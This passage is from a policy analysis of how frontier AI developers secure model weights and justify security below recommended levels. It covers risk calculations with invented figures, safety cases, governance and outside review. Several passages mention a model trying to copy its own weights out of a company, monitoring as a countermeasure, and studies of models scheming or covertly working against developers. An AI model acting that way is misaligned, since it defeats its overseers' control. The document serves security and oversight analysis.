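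Developers also have to filter data before training, so filtering can't compensate if a finished model's security turns out to be too weak. If a model trained on filtered data still reaches the threshold for biological weapons, the filtering has evidently left enough of the capability to matter.

Filtering the training data could keep a model below the capability threshold, and then no recommended security level would apply. That would be misleading if a thief could restore the missing ability for under $100. For security purposes, the developer should test the model after fine-tuning it on the kind of material the developer filtered out. Google doesn't specifically mention fine-tuning among the aids its testers may give a model.

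A newer method would let a developer keep the dangerous knowledge for trusted users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) trained models to hold each sensitive subject, such as virology, in a separate module that the developer can remove. With the module removed, the model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. The researchers fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens in this test, and they expect that more would restore part of the knowledge.

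This helps against theft only if the thief doesn't get the module too. A developer could keep the modules on better-protected servers than the rest of the model, which might be cheaper than raising security for everything. But small files are easier to steal. In the researchers' model of 800 million parameters, each module had about 49 million, so under a limit on outbound data, copying out a module would take about a sixteenth as long as copying out the model.

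### Patches, public health and social adaptation

Other defences lower *H* without changing the model. If software companies have fixed the weaknesses that a stolen model could find, the model is less useful to an attacker. Good disease surveillance and fast vaccine production would limit an outbreak whether or not someone used AI to cause it. These defences work against every attacker, including states that no developer can keep out. But the developer doesn't control them and can fairly count only those that already exist or will be ready in time.

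Google relies partly on defences of this kind when it recommends only level 2+ for models that help with cyber attacks or manipulation. For cyber attacks, it counts on automated defence and social adaptation after a model is stolen.

The cyber argument has some merit, because defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and they can start before any theft. But they can respond to a theft only if someone notices it, and a state that steals a model has good reason to hide it. The argument therefore depends partly on the monitoring that stronger security would provide. It also depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. A software company may write a patch within days, but hospitals and small firms can take much longer to install it, and attackers can use the stolen model in the meantime.

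Defenders also need a model about as good as the stolen one. If a thief takes the weights soon after training, defenders may not have one yet.

Google saves money and research time by choosing lower security, while the victims of an attack bear the losses and everyone else pays for new defences. The trade could still be justified, since slower innovation also harms the public, but a company is poorly placed to judge that alone. Google estimates neither the benefits of lower security nor the harms.

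For areas other than biological and similar weapons, Google has already used the prospect of social defences to justify security level 2+ instead of something higher. It would need evidence of new defences before using the same argument to go below 2+. For biological and similar weapons, Google argues the other way, because defences against some of them are hard to build. Public-health measures are therefore a weak reason to accept security below the recommended level in the area where mass deaths are most likely.

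### Why refusals and account controls do not count

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove or bypass refusals, classifiers and account controls, so these measures hinder only the developer's own customers. When Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4, it used classifiers and jailbreak monitoring for people using the model through Anthropic, and separate security controls to protect the weights. Anthropic's tests suggested that the classifiers could substantially reduce successful jailbreaks. But even classifiers that blocked every jailbreak would not make the weights harder to steal, and they might make theft slightly more tempting to someone who can no longer get the answers they want through Anthropic.

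Unlearning and circuit breaking look more promising because they change the model's weights, so a thief who steals the model also gets the safeguard. But they are fragile. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia text. These methods might delay an unskilled thief, but a developer shouldn't count on them alone to make up for much of the missing security.

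Some deployment mitigations can compensate for weaker security in only one case, when a model tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Google counts this among the dangers that security should prevent, and notes that RAND did not design its scale for that purpose. Staff may be able to stop the attempt by monitoring what the model does and restricting the tools it can use. The same monitoring would probably miss a human thief who never interacts with the model.

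### Limited release and copying through outputs

A developer that is worried about theft might release its model to only a few customers or hold it back entirely. Thieves can still steal an unreleased model, so withholding it removes only the exposure that serving it adds, such as internet-facing systems and copies in extra data centres. If the chance of theft were 10% a year and serving the model accounted for 3 of those percentage points, cancelling the release would still leave a 7% chance. These figures are invented, and serving's real share of the risk could be much larger or smaller.

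How much withholding a model reduces the risk of theft depends on what the developer does with it instead. If hundreds of employees keep using it for research, many of the same people and machines still have access to the weights. The risk falls much further if the developer deletes most copies and keeps the rest offline. A small release can also reduce the risk, but only if the developer runs the model at fewer sites. A staged release like that of Gemini 4 Argon limits misuse by customers from the first day, but its effect on theft depends on how many people, machines and sites still have access to the weights.

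Holding a model back can also give a developer less reason to rely on outside defences, because fewer defenders can use the model to find flaws. The developer could give it to selected security teams first, which would keep most of the defensive benefit of a release but add some exposure.

Limited release does more against distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to a very large number of questions and trains another model on them. Weight security can't stop this, because the person doesn't need access to the weights. Account bans and user verification can stop some of it, which slows the spread of the model's abilities but doesn't make its weights any safer.

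Theft of a model's weights still matters even if competitors can distill the model, which means training a new model on its outputs. Rathi and Radford describe an experiment in which Lee and colleagues distilled a model that had unlearned a topic. The new model performed like one trained only on harmless data. Similarly, a competitor who distills a model may not get the knowledge that it refuses to share, while someone who steals the weights gets all of it.

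## How the remaining risk is judged

Compensating measures rarely remove all the risk from weak security, so the developer has to decide whether it can accept what is left. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without mitigations, and residual risk is what remains after the developer applies them. Risk acceptance is the decision that the residual risk is low enough to release the model.

Google measures the inherent risk of misuse against a world without generative AI, but it can also consider similar public models when it judges residual risk. A model's residual risk could therefore fall just because other companies had released similar models.

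### Google's five steps

Google repeats its risk management process on successive versions of a model, before and after deployment:

1. In risk identification, Google looks for ways its models could cause significant or severe harm, then develops scenarios and capability thresholds for them.
2. In the inherent risk assessment, it tests how close a model is to each threshold.
3. In risk mitigation, it applies security and deployment mitigations.
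4. In the residual risk assessment, it evaluates how much risk remains after those mitigations.
5. In the risk acceptance determination, it decides whether that risk is low enough for further development or deployment.

In the earlier example, a model has accelerated AI research while its weights are secured at level 2+ instead of the recommended level 3. It isn't clear that a security shortfall requires a residual risk assessment, because Google describes the assessment as part of evaluating deployment mitigations. The assessment still seems like the natural place to work out how much this shortfall matters.

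Another problem is that Google defines residual risk as what remains after it has implemented "all planned mitigation strategies". If it planned to reach level 3 in six months, this definition would let it assess the risk as if the weights were already at level 3 when they were still at 2+. The security test is a little safer here, because its example refers to mitigations "already in place".

### What Google considers for deployment mitigations

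Google lists five groups of factors that a residual risk assessment for misuse could consider. All of them concern deployment mitigations, but each has a fairly obvious counterpart for theft, suggested in the right-hand column.

| Factor | What Google considers | Possible counterpart for theft |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance suggest that attackers could get round the safeguards | Whether testers can reach the weights and copy them |
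| Likelihood and consequences | The chance and results of misuse, of later gains in capability, and of someone disabling the mitigations | Who would try to steal the weights, and what they could do with them |
| Scope | Whether the deployment is small and private or large and public | How many people, machines and sites have access to the weights |
| Other models | What other public models can do and how well their mitigations work | Whether equivalent weights are public or easier to steal |
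| Past incidents | How often people have tried to misuse similar models, and with what results | Known thefts and attempted thefts, here and at similar companies |

For ML R&D and misalignment risks, Google leaves out the comparison with other models and adds the model's own propensity to cause harm. This propensity would matter for theft mainly if a model might try to copy its own weights.

### The asymmetry between deployment and security

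Google asks for much less evidence about security. The penetration testing it mentions covers its security infrastructure in general. Google doesn't commit to testing whether someone could copy a particular model's weights, or to deciding beforehand which test result would be good enough.

Some parts of the framework support a broader reading, in which a Google safety case could cover theft. Google defines misuse risk to include harm from "exfiltrated" (stolen) models. Its definition of a safety case also refers to the severe risks associated with a model's CCLs, and theft is one source of those risks.

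But Google requires the safety case only in its process for deployment mitigations, which assesses how much a proposed deployment would increase the likelihood of harm. Someone could steal weights from a training cluster even if the model were never deployed, so an assessment could fully meet Google's requirement without mentioning that kind of theft. The asymmetry therefore exists in what Google requires, although Google could choose to do more.

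Google's reason for treating security and deployment mitigations differently is sensible but limited. Google sets security levels in advance, whereas deployment mitigations depend more on the capability and need more iteration, so Google specifies a process for developing and reviewing them. A team that reaches the recommended security level hardly needs a new argument for it, because the level already has a published rationale. A written argument would be most useful when a team misses that level, because the team then has neither the published rationale to rely on nor an equivalent process to follow.

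One finding in the framework suggests how brief an adequacy judgement might be. Google writes that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address the risk of its own staff misusing models at the misuse thresholds. It concludes that it needs no additional mitigations at this stage, but gives no supporting test results or estimates.

Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has a similar emphasis. It includes sections on what the model's misuse safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. Its "Safety and Security Mitigations" chapter has headings for training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, AI control and trusted access, but none for protecting the weights.

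### A simple model of theft risk

A developer could estimate the risk from theft separately for each class of attacker:

severe events per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance of severe misuse after a theft

Suppose that groups in RAND's OC3 class, such as criminal hackers, make 0.5 theft attempts a year and that 5% of successful thefts lead to severe misuse. These figures are invented, like the others in the calculations below.

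| Security | Chance of success | Severe events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended level | 2% | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Existing security | 10% | 0.0025 | 400 years |
| Existing security with a compensating measure | 4% | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The compensating measure removes three-quarters of the risk that the shortfall added. The remaining risk is still twice what it would be at the recommended level, and the calculation can't settle whether that is acceptable.

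The chance of misuse has to include harm by anyone who later gets a copy, since a criminal group might sell or publish the weights. It also has to cover all of the model's dangerous capabilities together, because a thief gets them all at once, although Google describes the mitigations needed for each threshold separately. This could soon matter. In passages of the October report that thezvi quotes, Google says it cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without mitigations, is approaching both the cyber and the CBRN CCL.

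The added risk also depends on how long the exception lasts. Three months at the existing security would add 0.0005 expected severe events, compared with 0.002 for a full year. However, a stolen copy still works after the exception ends, so the chance of misuse has to include later years.

Repeating the calculation for several classes helps show where a shortfall matters most. Here the recommended level is 3, and the two success figures are for the recommended security and the existing security.

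| Attackers | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Severe misuse after theft | Events per year, recommended | Events per year, existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | 2 | 0.5% / 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| OC3 | 0.5 | 2% / 10% | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| OC4 | 0.2 | 40% / 50% | 1% | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | | 0.0014 | 0.0037 |

OC3 groups account for almost nine-tenths of the added risk, so compensating measures should target them. But even at the recommended level, there would be 0.0014 severe events a year, more than half from state-backed attackers that level 3 isn't meant to stop. So a developer that meets the recommended level has also accepted some risk, even if it has never estimated how much.

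### How much the inputs affect the result

A developer can probably estimate the chance that an attempted theft succeeds better than the other inputs, because it can test its own defences. It knows much less about how many groups will try to steal its weights, since some attempts go unnoticed. The chance of severe misuse after a theft may be the least certain input, because the few known leaks of leading models offer little guidance on what someone would do with a far more capable one.

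The table shows how the result for OC3 groups, 0.0025, changes when one input is varied at a time. The ranges are wider for inputs that a developer can't test.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Severe events per year | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.00125 to 0.005 | 4 |
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.1 to 5 | 0.0005 to 0.025 | 50 |
| Severe misuse after theft | 5% | 0.5% to 50% | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 100 |

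The estimate runs from one severe event every 40,000 years, with every input at the low end of its range, to one every two years, with every input at the high end. A developer could support almost any decision by choosing figures from these ranges.

Comparisons between security levels are much more reliable than totals. If the chance of success rises from 2% to 10%, severe events become five times as likely, whatever the values of the other two inputs, as long as they don't change. This suggests a practical standard, under which security is "adequate" if the existing controls and compensating measures together keep the risk from theft no higher than the recommended level would. In the example, the system with a 4% chance of success would not meet it. Google doesn't adopt this standard. A developer that wanted to accept more risk would also need to defend the total.

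Even the chance that an attack would succeed is hard to establish by testing, because each test that imitates a large OC3 operation could cost $1 million. If such an attack succeeded 45% of the time, five full-scale test attacks would still all fail about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate above 2% with the same confidence, a company would need about 150 failed test attacks in a row, at a cost of up to $150 million.

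Testing the steps of an attack separately, such as getting into the network, reaching the weights and copying them out unnoticed, is cheaper than testing the whole attack. If each of these three steps had a 27% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 2% of the time. But that is only true if the attacker has to complete every step and success at one doesn't make the next easier. An employee who already has access to the weights might face only the last step, with a 27% chance of success.

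### Proportionality and fixed limits

Google does not say how much risk it considers acceptable, and relies instead on proportionality and partly subjective judgement. Flynn and colleagues' announcement of version 3.0 described "holistic assessments" that include explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, though such decisions can be made without a numerical threshold.

Proportionality is a good reason to protect a more dangerous model better, but it is less useful for deciding when protection is good enough. Someone who cared a lot about fast research might call 0.0025 severe events a year proportionate, while someone else might insist on 0.0005.

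The main argument for holistic judgement is that the evidence doesn't support precise estimates. The developer in the example could meet a limit of 0.001 severe events a year by lowering its estimate of attempts from 0.5 to 0.2 a year, without improving its security. A holistic assessment can also take account of evidence that is hard to put into a formula, such as intelligence about a group that has started to target AI companies.

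Fixed limits can also apply to the wrong thing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared how developers set their risk tolerance in 2025. Most used qualitative thresholds, but xAI used numbers. It required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute noted that xAI had not tied these limits to specific threats or safeguards. A model could have met both limits even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

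The argument for fixed limits is that a developer can set them before it knows which model they will affect. A holistic judgement is difficult to prove wrong, because the developer can always give more weight to the favourable evidence. thezvi complains that Google's October report compares Gemini 4 Argon with different earlier models on different measures, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, which has little to do with theft, but a company could choose its comparisons in the same way when judging its security.

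A safety margin can make a fixed limit more robust. If the limit were 0.001 and a developer thought its estimate might be ten times too low, it could aim for 0.0001. A margin doesn't help much when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of thousands, as in the example.

Fixed limits therefore seem more useful for things a developer can check than for the total risk. A developer could require that no single employee can copy the weights, that copying them over the network takes at least ten days, and that an exception ends after three months. It would still have to judge whether these limits were strict enough, but it could not meet them by changing an estimate.

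### What a safety case for a security exception would have to argue

A safety case would at least make the developer's judgement easier to check. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for a different danger, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The company argued that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

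In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined that argument over three months, with limited contact with Google DeepMind. They praised its clear structure but found important gaps. For example, Google DeepMind listed several considerations that could undermine its argument but did not estimate the resulting risk or explain why it was acceptable. Stating only that security is "adequate" would have the same weakness.

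The reviewers held the safety case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although it was unclear whether Google had used it to make one. They said the gaps reflected the state of the field and not just Google DeepMind's work. Their findings about stealth don't apply to theft, but many of their recommendations do.

For the model at level 2+, Google might argue that, until a stated date and for a stated use, theft poses no more risk than it would at level 3. It would have to show:

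- where every copy of the weights is and who can reach it;
- which ways of stealing the weights the missing controls would have blocked, and why the list is complete;
- how well other measures block those routes, with test results;
- what a thief could do with the weights, including after further training;
- how much risk remains and why Google accepts it;
- what would end the exception early.

The number of people with access could by itself change the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "internal deployment" in Google DeepMind's safety case meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. People can use a model without having access to its weights, so an argument about theft would need a separate count of those who have that access. If each of them had a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the expected number of attempts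 per year would be 0.001 for 100 people and 0.1 for 10,000.

A safety case can also depend on a plausible premise that nobody has tested. Google DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but Barrett and colleagues found little support for this beyond intuition. They gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error placed unintended orders for 45 minutes. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, not stealth.

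An argument for a security exception might rest on a similar premise, such as that vetted employees don't steal. For the model at 2+, the riskiest premise may be Google's expectation that the weights are much less useful without its research workflows. Google could test this by giving the weights to a separate team without those workflows and measuring how much the team could speed up research.

More tests don't necessarily provide more evidence. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness essentially measured whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Likewise, eleven penetration tests that all started with a fraudulent email would reveal little about the risk from a bribed engineer.

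The developer also has to define the harm it is trying to prevent. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, so smaller attacks count and a theft is more likely to lead to misuse that qualifies as severe.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers set a maximum tolerable probability for each hazard and show that the remaining risk is below it. This would give a security exception the numerical limit that Google's framework lacks. In their own review, however, they decided not to publish numerical scores for how strongly the tests supported Google DeepMind's claims, partly because the necessary estimates were highly subjective. Their recommendation is still useful for security, because a developer could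 avoid the least certain inputs by setting a target for the chance of theft relative to the chance at the recommended security level.

They also argue that product testing must be accompanied by evidence about the organisation that runs the product. If an exception relied on approval by two people, for example, the safety case could include records of how often approvers refuse requests, or the results of deliberately submitting improper requests to see whether anyone objects.

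The reviewers also want developers to state how long a safety case is valid and what would invalidate it. For a security exception, these conditions could include a new version of the model, more people or sites with access, or a failed test of a compensating measure. A fixed end date would be useful even if none of these happened, because attackers' methods improve.

The review alone took about four person-months, and a company might close a small security gap sooner than it could write and defend a full safety case. For an exception that lasts three weeks and involves a dozen people, a few pages might be enough, provided they list the missing controls, the reason for accepting the risk and the end date. An exception for the whole life of a widely used model would need much more.

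## Who reviews the decision inside and outside the company

A written case for weaker security does little good unless someone who can reject it reads it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive takes part in the final decision. Google does not name the person or committee that decides. Outside researchers now study all three companies' models, but mostly examine what the models can do and how they behave, which reveals little about how well the weights are protected.

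### Google's unnamed decision-makers

Suppose Google's security staff find that the model in the earlier example, which has accelerated AI research, is still secured at level 2+ when Google recommends level 3. The framework doesn't specify whom they should tell. In a single paragraph on governance, Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating a problem.

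Google requires an "appropriate governance function" to approve external deployments and high-risk internal ones. But that body's stated task is to review the residual risk assessment, which concerns deployment mitigations. For security, Google writes only that "we" assess whether the existing level is adequate. The same people may well decide both questions in practice, but under the text as written, Google could grant an exception for further training without that body's approval, because training is not a deployment.

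The GovAI commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin. It points out that Google does not say who makes each decision, who can stop a deployment, how staff should escalate a concern, or how the company settles internal disputes. Disagreement seems especially likely over a security exception. The security staff may want to restrict access to the weights, while the researchers who use the model every day may want to keep working. The framework does not specify whose view would prevail.

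Google's senior management might learn of an exception later. At least once a year, Google assesses whether it has followed the framework, and "corporate governance bodies" review the result. But because the framework permits exceptions, the assessors could truthfully report that Google had complied, without mentioning any exceptions.

### When Google would tell a government

Google aims to share information with government authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This may include the model's characteristics, its evaluation results and Google's plans to reduce the risk.

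Whether an exception could trigger this depends partly on why Google found the security adequate. If compensating measures had reduced the chance of theft to what level 3 would allow, Google would have little to report. If Google had instead relied on comparing its model with similar ones, it would have shown only that other companies' weights were as easy to steal as its own. The danger to the public could still be material, and a government might want to know about it.

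The word "unmitigated" probably rules out even that case. Read literally, it excludes any model with some protection, and level 2+ is substantial protection. Google more likely means a risk that remains unacceptable after mitigation, but that would also exclude a model that had passed the security test. On either reading, Google would hardly ever contact a government about an exception it had judged adequate.

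Google might have to consider disclosure earlier, after its staff find a shortfall and before anyone decides whether to accept it. But Google sets no deadline, and it "aims" to share information only when doing so would help make frontier AI safer. It also decides for itself whether the risk is material.

### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides, so the group cannot block a release by itself. The company's *Preparedness Framework* allows the board to reverse that decision, but the board would first need to hear about the exception.

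In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about moving a model towards release, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Because OpenAI wrote "may", it is unclear whether the group would review every security shortfall. If OpenAI relied on its marginal risk provision, it would also have to acknowledge the change publicly.

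Someone also has to establish that there is a shortfall. At OpenAI this probably requires finding both that the model has crossed a capability threshold and that the security of its weights is too weak. The finding about capabilities would naturally come from the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

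The approval process may also change when OpenAI rewrites the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Unlike the earlier version with required safeguards, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the whole industry should do at each capability threshold from what Anthropic plans to do itself. One threshold covers models that could replace the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for these models. For its own, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already applies at the threshold below.

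Anthropic can therefore proceed with security below its own recommendation without making an exception. It mainly has to explain itself in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In the report, Anthropic describes the protections for each model covered, estimates the remaining risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It also promises to discuss whether its models have crossed the industry thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. Outsiders could learn from this that Anthropic's weights were less secure than the company recommends, whereas Google does not promise to disclose such a shortfall in its own security.

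A Risk Report goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

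The board and the Trust receive the criticism as well as the report, so they can see what the company's own staff objected to, but normally after the decision. The report needs their approval only if an argument about marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision.

Under this rule, the board and the Trust could each stop Anthropic if it accepted weak security because its competitors' security was no better. They could not do so if Anthropic relied on a compensating measure, even if nobody had tested the measure properly. Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, or what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

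Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. This addresses the problem with Google's disclosure aim. Anthropic may have a reason to proceed based on a comparison with competitors, but it still has to describe the danger that remains.

A Risk Report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may follow six months later. If security slipped the day after that date, the public might not hear of it for about seven months, and a three-month exception could begin and end in that time. Anthropic does promise to report noteworthy departures from its described practices, including temporary ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its rule on approval by the board and the Trust refers only to Risk Reports.

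### Outside review of the Risk Reports

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A model that helped develop new biological weapons would not meet it, however weak its security, unless it could also automate AI research.

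The Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic added this power in April 2026, when it also let the Trust approve or reject the reviewers the company selects. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential information.

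Outside reviewers receive an almost complete report within a week of the board receiving it, and are asked to comment within 30 days. A decision could be more than a month old before the public reads an independent opinion on it. For weight security, the larger limitation is that they review only a document. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but doesn't promise to let them inspect its servers or test its access controls. They could point out that the report doesn't explain how Anthropic would stop a dishonest engineer, but without that access they could not check whether the controls it describes work.

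Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The third party does not assess whether the results were good. Such a check can find lapses like the four Anthropic listed in its own 2024 review, which included a set of evaluations it finished three days late. All four involved capability tests rather than security.

Anthropic's employees may be a better check on weight security than reviewers. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and an engineer who knows that a control is switched off half the time could immediately recognise a misleading description that a reviewer might never detect. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these complaints, whether or not Anthropic has substantiated them.

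| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Not named | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Not stated for individual decisions | A committee oversees; the board can reverse decisions | Normally informed afterwards; must approve, with the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Public notice of weaker security | No commitment | Required if OpenAI lowers it under the marginal risk provision | Risk Report every three to six months |
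| Outside review of the decision | Where "required or appropriate" | No fixed requirement | Required only under narrow conditions; otherwise at the Trust's request |

### Testing a model and testing its security

Companies often invite outsiders to test what a model can do. OpenAI began using independent evaluations before release with GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside groups tested GPT-5's offensive cyber skills, its ability to plan laboratory work and its ability to deceive, among other things. These testers mainly need access to the model. They can write their own questions, run them remotely and compare the answers with those of other models.

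To test the security of the weights, an assessor needs enough access to the company to learn where the copies are, who can reach them and what happens when someone tries to move one. The most useful results are also the most dangerous to publish. An assessor with this access also becomes another insider who could steal the weights or lose a password.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the usual division of work between a company and outside reviewers. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself strengthened the encryption and protection of the model's weights, and planned to ask governments and independent organisations to evaluate its cyber capabilities. Those evaluations could establish how damaging a theft of the weights would be, but not how likely it was.

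Even unusually deep outside work has followed this pattern. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the non-profit METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR also received confidential information about the models' capabilities, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing, but the report does not list weight security among these topics.

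METR's format would still suit security reviews well. METR assessed whole companies and intends to repeat the assessment periodically, independently of model releases. The same staff and servers often protect several models, and a thief can strike at any time, so a review tied to one launch could easily miss the period when security is weakest.

As for independent assessments of security itself, the three companies have offered plans and promises more than results:

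- OpenAI has promised to publish summaries of outside audits.
- In 2024, Anthropic planned to hire a range of outside experts to attack its systems, with scenarios that included insiders and compromised software suppliers. It called its plans non-binding and did not promise to publish the findings.
- Google says that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, without saying whether outsiders do it or whether anyone outside sees the results.

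None of these statements tells an outsider whether a tester managed to copy the weights.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same on 12 September. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

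An auditor and a board committee could provide the review that a security exception needs, since the auditor could test the controls and the committee could refuse the exception. But the accord may not cover the security of model weights. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. "Safety controls" is as ambiguous as "safeguards" in OpenAI's framework and might not include protection against theft.

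OpenAI began its embedded assessments in November with four research organisations, and says that they support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives their subjects as alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
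- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it will look at how well they detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

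None of these assignments is about people stealing the weights. Apollo's comes closest, because a model that worked against its developers might try to copy itself out of the company. The assessors could complete all their agreed reviews without learning anything about a bribed employee.

Critics also doubt that the access matches Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of the promised employee-level access. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.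 OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks. This is a sensible precaution when Apollo is assessing a model's behaviour. It would be particularly awkward if OpenAI extended the programme to weight security, because the restriction could cover almost everything an assessor needs.

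### What a reviewer would need to see

A reviewer with suitable access could test an exception by checking each of the developer's claims against records and systems:

| Developer's claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Few people can reach the weights | Current permissions for every copy, taken from the systems themselves |
| Two people approve each access | Approval records that the reviewer selects at random |
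| Limits on outbound data would expose a theft | An unannounced attempt to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights |
| Similar models are no better protected | The evidence about the other company, with its date and source |
| The exception will end on time | The schedule and staff for the missing controls, and what happened to earlier exceptions |
| The right people agreed | The written decision, the names of those who approved it and any objections |

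The dummy file would be a modest extension of Anthropic's 2024 plan to plant fake weights in its systems as bait for intruders.

How much a review of records can show depends on who selects them. Suppose employees bypassed the two-person rule in 1% of cases, an invented figure. A random sample of 100 records would include at least one bypass about 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so about 95% of the time. If the company picked the 300 records, the reviewer could conclude very little from finding nothing wrong. The same problem arises if the company chooses whom the reviewer interviews, because its list may not include the engineer who knows about the bypass.

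A reviewer would also need enough time. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the researchers described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. A security review could face the same difficulty, since a large company's access logs are too long for a few people to read.

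Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that would let someone steal the weights. But if the delay lasted as long as the exception, the public would learn of the danger only after it had passed. A reviewer could avoid this by publishing the conclusion at once, for example that the existing controls do not make up for the missing ones, and withholding the technical details until the company had fixed the flaw.

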